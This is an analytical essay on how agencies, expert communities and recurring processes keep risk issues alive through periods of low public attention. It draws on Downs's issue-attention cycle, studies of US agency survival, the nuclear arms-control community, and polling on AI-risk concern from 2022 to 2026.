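# How Institutions Keep a Risk Issue Alive When Public Attention Fades: Nuclear Arms, Climate, Pandemics and AI

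## Attention peaks, quiet periods and what a standing body is

Public concern about large dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change tends to come in short peaks separated by long quiet periods, but the dangers do not follow the same pattern. Nuclear arsenals remain in years when newspapers hardly write about them, and a new virus can appear when most people have stopped thinking about the last one. Being prepared therefore requires sustaining work on an issue through the quiet periods. Societies commonly rely on institutions for this, including agencies, expert groups, funders, and reports or conferences that recur on a fixed schedule. Such institutions now matter for AI risk, the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Governments set up most of their AI risk bodies during or after a burst of public alarm in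 2023, and nobody knows how those bodies would fare if the alarm faded for a decade.

### The issue-attention cycle

The usual starting point is *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay by the American economist Anthony Downs (1972). The essay asked how long Americans would stay interested in the quality of their environment, which had suddenly become a national priority. Downs argued that public perception of most domestic crises follows a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom more than it reflects changes in real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

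In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and has alarmed some experts or interest groups, but not the public. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than after the public takes an interest; Downs gives racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public both alarmed about the problem and confident that the country can solve it soon. In the third stage, realising the cost of significant progress, people learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifice, partly because the problem grows out of arrangements that benefit millions. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams, but millions of people want to keep driving. The fourth stage is a gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people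 get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually going through the second stage.

In the final, post-problem stage, the issue moves into what Downs calls a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals. The organisations, programmes and policies that the government may have created during the peak "almost always persist" and often go on having some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the agency at the centre of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as a central public issue, but the OEO still existed, and Downs judged that many of its programmes had succeeded with far less money than it would have taken to reduce poverty decisively. He added that a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention and effort,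 on average, than one the public has yet to discover.

His main stated reason for that higher average is that an old issue can recapture public interest from time to time, or part of it can become attached to a newer problem. He holds that institutions outlast attention and that attention later settles at a higher level than before, but he does not argue that the institutions produce the attention.

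The OEO turned out to be an awkward example, because its opponents eventually got rid of it. *A Mission Without Precedent* (LaRochelle, 2023) traces its later history. In 1966 its director, Sargent Shriver, asked for $3.5 billion and Congress appropriated $1.6 billion for poverty programmes. Richard Nixon tried to abolish the agency in 1973 and failed. It became the Community Services Administration in 1974, and the Reagan administration closed that on 30 September 1981. In LaRochelle's account, Nixon's attempt was haphazard and openly political, while Reagan gave the job to a skilled administrator who knew how to dismantle an agency. Downs's "almost always" was therefore too strong, at least for an agency with determined opponents, although seventeen years is still a long time for an agency to last after public attention has peaked.

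In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, the political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea on changes in US federal organisations and named these different fates. They call it maintenance when an organisation continues with the same task, succession when another organisation replaces it on a similar problem, and termination when the government abolishes it without replacing it. In these terms, the OEO went through succession in 1974 and its successor met termination in 1981. Peters and Hogwood also note that Downs left open whether a government acts before or after the public realises what a solution will cost. The order matters a good deal because programmes and agencies that officials have already set up will not vanish by themselves when interest drops, but if interest drops first, there may be nothing to persist.

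Downs thought a problem was likely to follow the cycle if it hurt a minority much more than the majority, arose from arrangements that brought large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority, and had no lasting power to excite. AI risk fits this description only in part. AI's benefits are widespread. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on the blog SmarterArticles, reports an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But an AI catastrophe would not be confined to a minority, and new models and incidents keep giving journalists something to report. On Downs's reasoning, attention to AI risk might therefore fall less far, or return sooner, than attention to poverty did.

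### Troughs, standing bodies and four ways to sustain an issue

A trough is a period of years in which news coverage, searches or polls show low public attention to an issue that peaked earlier. A quiet summer is too short to count, and an issue the public has never noticed is in Downs's pre-problem stage rather than a trough.

A standing body is an organisation or recurring process with its own staff, money or mandate that does not need fresh public attention to continue. Peters and Hogwood chose organisations as their evidence for a similar reason. Organisations are "real" in that they have founding laws, employees and budgets, and an observer can date their beginning and end. Meeting the definition does not guarantee that a body will survive. The OEO was a standing body with a statute, a staff and a budget, but a later government closed it. Standing is also a matter of degree, since an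 agency with a permanent statute is more firmly established than an office that a minister created by announcement and can dissolve the same way.

A movement, by contrast, consists of many people and groups who share an aim but no employer, and its strength rises and falls with the number who turn up. A campaign makes one demand and ends when it succeeds or its organizers give up. An example is the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training the largest AI systems for six months. A single law is closer to a standing body because it binds people even when no one is thinking about it, but someone else must study how the danger changes and draft revisions. One form often leads to another. A movement may press for a law, and the law may create an agency, as the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 created the OEO.

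Such a body can "sustain" an issue in four senses. It may keep expertise, as a public health agency does by employing influenza specialists between pandemics. It may keep the issue on the official agenda, as the UN climate conference does by bringing governments together almost every year, whatever their voters are worried about. It may revive public attention, as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* tries to do with its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. Each new setting gives newspapers a reason to write about nuclear war. Or it may keep protective action going, as the United States does by holding smallpox vaccine decades after the last natural case.

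A body can achieve one of these aims and do badly at another because they depend on different things. Keeping expertise requires salaries and a reason for good people to stay. Keeping a place on the agenda requires a mandate that obliges officials to attend, or at least makes absence embarrassing. Public attention depends on journalists and events, which no agency controls. Protective action requires money and often authority over people who would rather not comply. An annual conference can therefore keep a subject in front of ministers for thirty years while the danger grows. Similarly, a vaccine stockpile can serve its purpose without any press coverage. The OEO in Downs's essay is a mixed case, because its programmes continued at reduced strength after poverty had lost its central place in public debate. The aims can also conflict, since staff who warn the public loudly may lose the access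 to officials that they need to influence the agenda.

### Public attention to AI risk since 2014

People in the field usually say that attention first rose in 2014 and 2015, was low from about 2016 to 2021, peaked in 2023, dipped in 2024 and 2025, and reached a new high in 2026. The measurements support some parts of this account better than others. Our World in Data notes that there is little opinion data on AI that can be compared over many years.

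The visible causes of the first rise were the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, and public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk at about the same time. News coverage of AI in general also grew in those years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reviews earlier studies and finds that reporting on AI began to grow around 2014 to 2016, by orders of magnitude in some of them. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covers thirty years of news articles, puts the start in 2009 and finds that optimistic and pessimistic articles both multiplied, with optimistic ones two to three times as common over the whole period. Most of this coverage had little to do with catastrophe. According to an earlier study summarised in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), business and technology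 were the main subjects of AI stories in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018.

Counts of AI stories cannot settle whether interest in AI risk fell between 2016 and 2021. Neither can the two polling series on extinction, which began in December 2022 and April 2023. The polls do show that awareness was low when they began. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, first asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction, only 7% named AI or something like it, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. So the years before 2023 were quiet in the sense that few people had the subject in mind. It is much less certain that they were a trough after a peak in 2015, and for most of the public the pre-problem stage may describe them better.

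The 2023 peak is easier to see. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the call for a pause followed within days, and in May several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In April YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share answering "more concerned" jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

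After that the series part company. The table gives the percentage of Americans who chose each answer.

| Year | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov question) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew question) | Name AI unprompted among three extinction risks (Observatory question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not asked | 37 | not asked |
| 2022 | not asked | 38 | 7 (December) |
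| 2023 | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 52 | 12 (April) |
| 2024 | 36 (November to December) | 51 | 15 (April) |
| 2025 | 37 (March), 43 (June) | 50 | 24 (December) |
| 2026 | 61 among liberals, 44 among conservatives | 52 (June) | 34 |

Concern dipped on the YouGov question. It stood at 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November of that year, and at 36% a year later, in a survey of 1,110 adults that the trade site MarketingProfs reported. It was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% by June, when YouGov gave the margin of error as about four points. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the 36% reading is too large to put down to sampling error. Other evidence also suggests a dip. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of what it calls "AI panic", describes a peak followed by a fall, and Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved gradually for two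 years before it slipped from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

The Pew question shows a jump and then a plateau, with no real dip. But the plateau hides opposite movements in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026 the "more concerned" share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The Existential Risk Observatory's figures rise in every survey, but with about 300 respondents each time, the small step from 12% to 15% could be chance, and the Observatory itself cautions against reading much into the 34% alone. It also ran no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, when the YouGov figure reached its lowest point, so it could have missed a short dip. The gap matters because an unprompted question like the Observatory's comes closest to measuring attention, whereas asking people whether they fear extinction by AI already draws their attention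 to it.

There is little dispute that attention to AI risk reached a high in 2026, though its size is hard to state. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. SmarterArticles describes how his resignation and a colleague's estimate of the odds of human extinction spread through the world's press. Eight days later Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). At the end of the month Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 46% from 2023, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a weaker condition than YouGov's "will cause the end". YouGov's own question suggests a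 narrower change. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but moving only from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Even at this high, concern about AI risk did not make it a top priority for American voters. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that their top issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Downs was writing about issues at the centre of public attention, so by that standard AI risk may not have fully peaked yet.

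The YouGov dip, if it counts as a trough, was shallow and lasted less than two years, and more than a third of Americans were still concerned at its lowest point. It is the only one that most government bodies for AI risk have been through. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the United States announced its own the same year, and the European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024. None of them has yet worked through a long period of low public interest. The field's older organisations, which did work through the quiet years before 2023, were mostly private or academic and relied on donations and grants.

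## The argument that institutions sustain an issue, premise by premise

Anyone who founds a standing body in the hope that it will carry an issue through a trough relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Peaks of attention leave organisations behind.
2. These organisations outlast the peak.
3. During the trough they keep expertise, a place on the official agenda, or protective action.
4. The next response to the danger is better than it would have been without them.

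The argument fails if any of its premises is false. The evidence for them is uneven, because political scientists can use government directories to count the agencies created and abolished, but nobody can observe how a country would have handled a pandemic without its health agency.

### Whether peaks leave organisations behind

Peters and Hogwood took their data from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government. They tried to record every organisational change between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982, found 2,071, and sorted them into fifteen policy areas and a remainder. They coded each change as an initiation (the government set up a completely new organisation), a succession or a termination. Some of the coding required judgement, though they say most of the doubtful cases concerned which kind of succession had occurred. Their tables add up to 786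 initiations, 973 successions and 312 terminations.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s with the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's recovery programme. Welfare and transport peaked in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. Some peaks were much sharper than others. Environmental policy had two thirds of all its events in its peak decade, while natural resources had 29%.

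To find out whether these peaks followed public concern, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Twelve of the policy areas came up in the answers. In seven, organisational activity and public concern peaked in the same decade, and in four more, activity peaked in the decade after. The exception was welfare, where activity peaked in the 1960s, before public concern did. By chance, the two peaks would fall in the same decade about one time in five, or in two to three of the twelve areas, so seven is a fairly strong result. The match is weaker for new organisations alone, which peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, in the decade after in four and in the decade before in three.

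Because the comparison is by decade, an agency founded in 1941 counts as simultaneous with a peak of concern in 1949, and the data cannot show whether public concern or new agencies came first. The defence result is also partly inferred. Between 1942 and 1945 Gallup often asked for the most important problem "other than winning the war", so Peters and Hogwood had to assume that defence ranked first in the 1940s. A harder problem is that a war or an oil shortage can both alarm the public and lead the federal government to create new offices, without the alarm causing their creation. Peters and Hogwood accept this and separate cycles that begin with such events from cycles that begin with a politician's priorities.

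The defence figures show both what the method can detect and what it misses. Peters and Hogwood do not print the figure for terminations, but readers can calculate it by subtracting initiations and successions from the total.

| Defence organisations | 1933–39 | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | 1970 to mid-1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiations | 6 | 100 | 39 | 8 | 13 |
| Successions | 6 | 112 | 27 | 17 | 17 |
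| Terminations | 1 | 38 | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| All events | 13 | 250 | 81 | 29 | 38 |

Activity rose from 13 events to 250, fell by two thirds in the 1950s and fell again in the 1960s, but stayed above 13. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern in international affairs, welfare, education and transport. Across these five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They took this as support for Downs's claim that attention settles at a higher level after the cycle than before it.

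The 66% average needs some care because it covers five areas that differ widely. Defence had about 49 events per period after its peak, against 13 before. Transport had 22 after its peak, against about 20 per decade before. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but its activity was about the same afterwards as before, and Peters and Hogwood did not include it in the average. Education's inclusion is doubtful because its total activity was highest in the 1970s, the last period in the data. It has a period after its peak only if we date its peak by the founding of new organisations.

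The periods also differ in length. The first lasts under seven years and the last about twelve and a half, so the apparent revival in defence, from 29 events to 38, disappears when measured in events per year.

Most importantly for the argument, terminations count as activity. If Congress abolished ten agencies in a year, that policy area would score ten events and look active. In defence, the government founded new organisations at about the same yearly rate in the 1960s as in the 1930s. The extra activity in the 1960s consisted of replacements and closures. Maintenance, where an agency simply carries on, produces no event. The data therefore support the claim that peaks leave organisations behind, but they cannot show how many were still at work twenty years later.

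### How long the organisations last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 of the earlier group no longer existed. That was 15% of the 1923 agencies, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). Kaufman concluded that agencies are very durable, though not immortal.

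A quarter-century later, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reported nearly the opposite result. Of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Part of the gap arises because they counted different agencies. Kaufman looked at two dates fifty years apart, so an agency that Congress founded in 1933 and closed in 1943 never entered his data. One would expect a burst of public alarm to produce short-lived agencies like this. Kaufman also studied only the executive departments, where many of the organisations carried out core state functions. Boin and colleagues note that he admitted his selection leaned heavily towards continuity.

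The rest of the gap comes from how Kaufman and Lewis defined a death. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues point out in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, counts as a death because the Economic Policy Board absorbed it a year later. Peters and Hogwood would call many such cases successions, and in their data successions outnumber terminations by three to one. So the 59% figure overstates how often the government dropped a subject altogether. This matters for a risk issue because a successor may inherit the specialists and the files, although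 neither count shows how often that happened.

Lewis also left out advisory commissions, multilateral agencies, and research and educational institutions, so his survival rates do not cover several common kinds of organization that maintain expertise on a risk.

His statistical model is more useful for showing which agencies are likely to be terminated. An agency's risk of termination in a given year was about 67% higher under a president whose party differed from that of the president at its founding. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled the presidency and Congress at the founding and the other party later controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those the executive created alone.

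Using the same data, Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first, peaks about five years after its founding, and then declines. The accepted view, which Downs himself had stated in 1967, was that a bureau becomes less likely to die as it ages, which would make the first year the most dangerous. Carpenter and Lewis argue that because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be sure. If the American pattern held for AI bodies founded in 2023, their most dangerous year would be about 2028.

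Agencies created in a crisis can also lose the support of the party that created them. Boin and colleagues traced the 63 federal organisations that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, few closed in middle age, and 16 still existed in 2007. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress at the time of 83% of the closures, so the party that had founded these bodies usually shut them. The eight organisations based on an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, and the 25 based on a law lasted 36.9 years. Some of the early closures must reflect success or changed circumstances, because an office that hands out emergency relief has less to do once the emergency ends. With a risk issue, however, the danger may remain when the emergency seems to be over.

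So agencies often outlast the peak of public attention, but their survival is far from assured and depends a good deal on their legal form and on who wins elections. Lewis's model doesn't measure attention, so it remains open whether low attention itself endangers an agency. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Carpenter and Lewis observe that agencies rarely make the news and that the news is usually bad when they do. A quiet period may even offer some protection.

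### What a surviving body does in the trough

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the best-known account of how a burst of attention can shape the quiet years after it. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes government as alternating between two kinds of process. Most of the time negative feedback prevails. Specialised institutions handle a subject by routine, and a push in one direction meets a push back, much as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets cold. Occasionally positive feedback takes over. Leaders talk about an issue, the public becomes more worried, and leaders then talk about it more. During the burst, the government creates new institutions or breaks up and redesigns old ones. Medicare, the health insurance programme that Congress created in 1965, came out of such a burst.

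When the burst of attention ends, the institutions it left behind remain and return to routine work. The public may forget the issue, but decisions made at the peak have already determined which officials deal with it, under what rules and with what money. Peters and Hogwood describe some of the practical consequences. Once an issue has an agency, nobody has to prove any longer that it is the government's business. The agency's staff have a professional interest in defending the work, and people who benefit from a programme often have a legal right to be consulted before it changes. These conditions could plausibly keep an issue on the official agenda while newspapers ignore it.

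Institutions that preserve expertise when public attention fades can also keep missing evidence that the danger has changed. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes how the standing networks of officials and interest groups that run a policy area work from a partial picture of the problem and set aside information that does not fit it. For years, the networks in charge of pesticides concentrated on agricultural output and treated environmental damage as irrelevant. Those in charge of civilian nuclear power concentrated on scientific progress in a similar way.

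The closest parallel outside government is what the sociologist Verta Taylor called an abeyance structure in 1989, an organisation that keeps a social movement going when the political climate is hostile. Taylor's case was the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for women's right to vote and continued to press for equal rights after the Second World War, when the press treated feminism as an embarrassment or an illness. The party's membership fell from 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign to about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, of whom only 200 were active.

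According to Taylor, those few members still played a crucial part in creating President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961, and in adding sex to the kinds of employment discrimination that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned. When activists founded the National Organization for Women in 1966, four of the ten signers of its original statement of purpose belonged to the party. The party's Washington headquarters later served as a base for a new generation of lobbyists. Taylor and Crossley's *Abeyance* (2022) now defines the term as a holding pattern that gives a movement continuity from one stage of mobilisation to the next.

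The way the party survived had drawbacks. Its leaders chose to keep it a small elite and stopped its state branches from recruiting more widely, and members complained that its head, Alice Paul, ran it like an autocrat. A more open party might have grown sooner or might have fallen apart, and we can't tell which from the record. The party is also a single case, and it attracts interest because the movement revived. Sociologists would be much less likely to notice a tiny organisation that kept going for twenty years and then closed without a revival.

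Taylor's case is still better evidence than the general theory, because Taylor names people who stayed with the cause through the quiet years and were there when it revived. The case shows that the party kept experienced people and kept a demand in front of officials, but not that it restarted public attention.

### Whether a visible institution lowers attention

Some political scientists have argued that institutions can shorten a peak in public attention. Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a government can calm the public by founding a regulatory agency, whatever the agency goes on to do. In his account, people assume the problem is being dealt with and stop pressing for action. Organised industries keep paying attention and can then get what they want from the regulator. If Edelman was right, an institution could preserve expertise on a danger while helping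 the public forget about it.

*Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) describes the dilemma this creates for campaigners. Stories of failure may raise alarm but lower people's trust that government can solve problems, while stories of success may build that trust but make people complacent. The paper reviews earlier experiments that point towards complacency. In one, by Hornsey and Fielding, an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions reduced people's sense of threat and did not make them more politically engaged. In another, Shepherd and Kay found that people who read about a government handling disasters competently were less engaged than people who read about incompetence.

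Thorson and Pralle's own pilot experiment did not find this effect. They gave 398 Americans a short mock article from *USA Today* about federal home visits to new parents, the No Child Left Behind education law or clean water policy. Some read a version that judged the policy a success, with the word "Success" stamped over a picture of Congress, and others read one that judged it a failure. The articles changed opinions of the policy, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 among those who read of success and 2.1 among those who read of failure. Those who read of success also trusted the government more to handle the issue, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. But both groups rated the issue equally important, at about 4 out of 5, and were equally willing to get involved with a charity working on it.

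This weakens the objection but does not refute it. Every group in the pilot read an article, and reading any article may have made the issue seem more important, which would have hidden a difference between the groups. The pilot also measured the effect of one article within minutes, whereas Edelman was describing a calm that sets in over months or years. Finally, the articles told people that a policy had worked, and most people never learn that much about an agency.

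Baumgartner and Jones cite work by Christopher Wlezien in which the public behaves like a thermostat, turning more conservative when policy becomes too liberal for its taste and more liberal when policy becomes too conservative. This suggests that people who see the government doing more about a risk will ask for less. Williams and Schoonvelde, in *It takes three*, asked how this could happen when most people know little about what the government does. Using American data from 1972 to 2007, they found that public preferences did respond to policy, and more strongly where the media covered the policy area more. If so, a new institution should reassure people mostly while it is in the news, near the peak of attention. Once attention fades, few people will have heard of the institution, so it can hardly be what keeps them calm.

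All of this evidence concerns what people want from government or how important they say an issue is, not how often they think about it. The timing of real events is also weak evidence. American concern about AI ending the human race fell in the year after the United States and Britain announced their AI safety institutes. That fits Edelman's account, but Downs would have predicted a fall from boredom alone.

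### The missing counterfactual

The claim that an institution improves the next response matters most in practice and is the hardest to test, because we can't observe what would have happened without the institution. If a country with a public health agency responds well to an epidemic, its universities and hospitals might have managed just as well without the agency. Even a bad response doesn't show that the agency failed to help, since the response might have been worse without it.

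The obvious substitute is to compare issues that have standing bodies with issues that do not. The trouble is that governments do not hand out institutions at random. They give them to problems that are serious, that have frightened the public or that have powerful supporters, and those problems would probably get a better response even with no institution. The difference one observes is then the sum of two parts:

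observed difference = effect of the body + (how issues with a body would have fared without it − how issues without a body did fare)

The part in brackets is the selection problem. Suppose we could score responses from 0 to 10, and the response to a disease with its own agency scored 7 while the response to a disease without one scored 4. If the first disease is so feared that the response would have scored 6 even without the agency, then the agency added only 1 point of the 3-point difference. Selection accounts for the other 2.

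Selection can also make a useful institution look useless. A country with frequent floods is likely to have a flood agency, and may still lose more lives to floods than a dry country without one, even if the agency saves lives.

Baumgartner and Jones argue that political scientists too often treat institutions as fixed causes of policy, when institutions are also effects of the politics around them. The evidence on the earlier premises has the same weakness. The higher activity that Peters and Hogwood found after a peak could come from the organisations the peak left behind. It could equally come from whatever made the issue important to begin with, since the Cold War would have kept defence planners busy under almost any set of agencies. A body that lasts thirty years has also usually had political supporters throughout, who may have done as much for the issue as the body did.

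Attention can also return for reasons that have little to do with any standing body. British public concern about the environment peaked in 2007, declined, and later rose sharply. Kirby, in *Modelling the fall and rise in the importance of the environment*, tracked public concern, media coverage and protest monthly from 2006 to 2019, and found that protest could raise public concern and that earlier public concern predicted protest. Standing bodies may have supplied the protesters with their facts, but a body's existence at the time of a revival is not enough to show that it caused the revival.

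Agency closures offer a partial way around this problem. Lewis's results imply that American agencies often end because their opponents have won an election, and an election can be decided by matters unrelated to the danger the agency monitored. What happens to the issue after such a closure is therefore better evidence of the agency's value than a comparison with issues that never had one. The United States closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999, and both closures allow a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is imperfect because politicians who abolish an agency probably care less about its subject, so a weak response afterwards may come from their indifference as much as from the loss of the agency.

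The other approach is to trace where the people, plans and supplies in a particular response came from. Taylor did this when she found members of the National Woman's Party among the founders of a new organisation. The connection is just as direct if doctors in an outbreak use vaccine that an agency has stored and replaced for ten years. Tracing works less well for an annual report or a conference, whose influence on a later decision may leave no record. Even in the clearest cases, it shows only that the institution contributed, and somebody else might have done the same work in its absence.

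## Expert communities: the arms-control specialists

Public fear of nuclear war faded quickly after 1963. Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and the reasoning behind it came from specialists who had worked on nuclear arms control in the 1960s. The specialists left enough papers and memories for historians to trace how their ideas spread, but historians still disagree about how much the specialists influenced the Soviet decision to sign.

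### What makes experts an epistemic community

Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

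1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
3. standards for judging whether a claim is sound;
4. a common policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

A lobby also has a policy project, but its aims come from its interests. Haas expects members of an epistemic community, but not of a lobby, to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about causes. In the international dispute over whaling, for example, the whale biologists formed an epistemic community, while the industry's managers were an economic interest group. Supporters of a social movement share values and goals but need not agree on how the problem works. Members of a profession share a body of knowledge but not a political aim. Economists are a profession, whereas Keynesian economists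 who work together to get their policies adopted may be an epistemic community.

In Haas's theory, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. After a shock, leaders may not know which course would serve even their own interests, so they ask specialists to explain causes and effects and to identify hopeless options. They may keep relying on the specialists after the shock has passed, especially if some of them have taken government posts. Haas adds that ties between members of an expert community give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and discourage them from recanting. This would help explain how a community could keep its members and its access to leaders when public attention fades.

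The theory rests on a narrow range of evidence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Researchers are also more likely to write up a case where the experts seem to have mattered.

### The quiet years after 1963

In the late 1950s Americans feared nuclear war and radioactive fallout from weapons tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved in September 1963, moved American and Soviet tests underground. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how quickly public concern then faded. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and war soon dropped off the list of problems people named. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions,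 disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

Poll questions about the most urgent problem measure priorities, so a new worry can push an old one down the list without making anyone less afraid of the old one. In 1969, when Gallup asked for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. Some of the fear probably persisted. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. But public attention to the danger was clearly low in this period, which Boyer dates from 1963 to the late 1970s.

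The danger had not gone away. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and both superpowers kept improving their weapons. Boyer thinks people relaxed partly because the treaties looked like progress and because underground tests gave television nothing to show. Activists also turned their attention to Vietnam. When the board of SANE, the main American organisation against nuclear testing, met in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on the agenda, and the other items all concerned Vietnam and related matters. Three years later SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its full name.

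The specialists had steadier employers. RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, paid mathematicians and economists to study nuclear strategy. From 1960, scholars at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a joint seminar on arms control. In the 1970s the Ford Foundation helped set up university centres for arms control, including one at Harvard that later helped fund a history of the arms-control community. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, offered some specialists government posts.

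Two older organizations were founded in 1945, when scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began to campaign for its control. The Federation of American Scientists lobbied in Washington, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* gave the field a magazine. Its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, was among the first to notice that public attention had faded, writing in January 1964 that Americans' "acute concern" about the arms race had not lasted long.

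The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs connected the Americans with their Soviet counterparts. They began in 1957 with money from one Canadian-American businessman, Cyrus Eaton, and brought together senior scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats Pugwash as a political actor in its own right that worked across national borders.

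The difference in funding largely explains who stayed active. The student groups and SANE relied on volunteers, who could leave for a more urgent cause. A physicist with a university chair or an economist on an Air Force contract could keep studying missiles regardless of public interest.

### From an argument about missile defence to a treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted systems that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Limits on a purely defensive weapon may seem perverse, so the specialists made a two-part argument for why two enemies should want them.

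The first concerns the arms race. If one country builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads, its rival can cancel the effect by building 150 more, and both will have spent a great deal of money for nothing.

The second argument is that a defence gives each government a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 150. A country that strikes first gets 850 through. If its attack leaves the victim with 200 warheads, only 50 get through in reply, compared with 200 if the attacker had no defence. The defence stops a much larger share of a weakened reply than of a full attack.

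*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces these ideas to American experts. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that armed forces must now exist chiefly to avert wars. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter's studies at RAND focused on whether bombers and missiles could survive a surprise attack. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, directed the staff of a government study of American defences in 1957 and became convinced that nothing could really protect the population in a global nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling then worked out how rivals could agree on steps that made their forces more stable without first trusting each other or disarming.

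These experts also held positions that let them press their ideas on the government. Wiesner sat on President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee and became President Kennedy's science adviser. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said publicly that American security depended on being able to destroy an attacker in retaliation. Adler argues that the American government chose the experts' theory as the basis for its negotiations with the Soviet Union.

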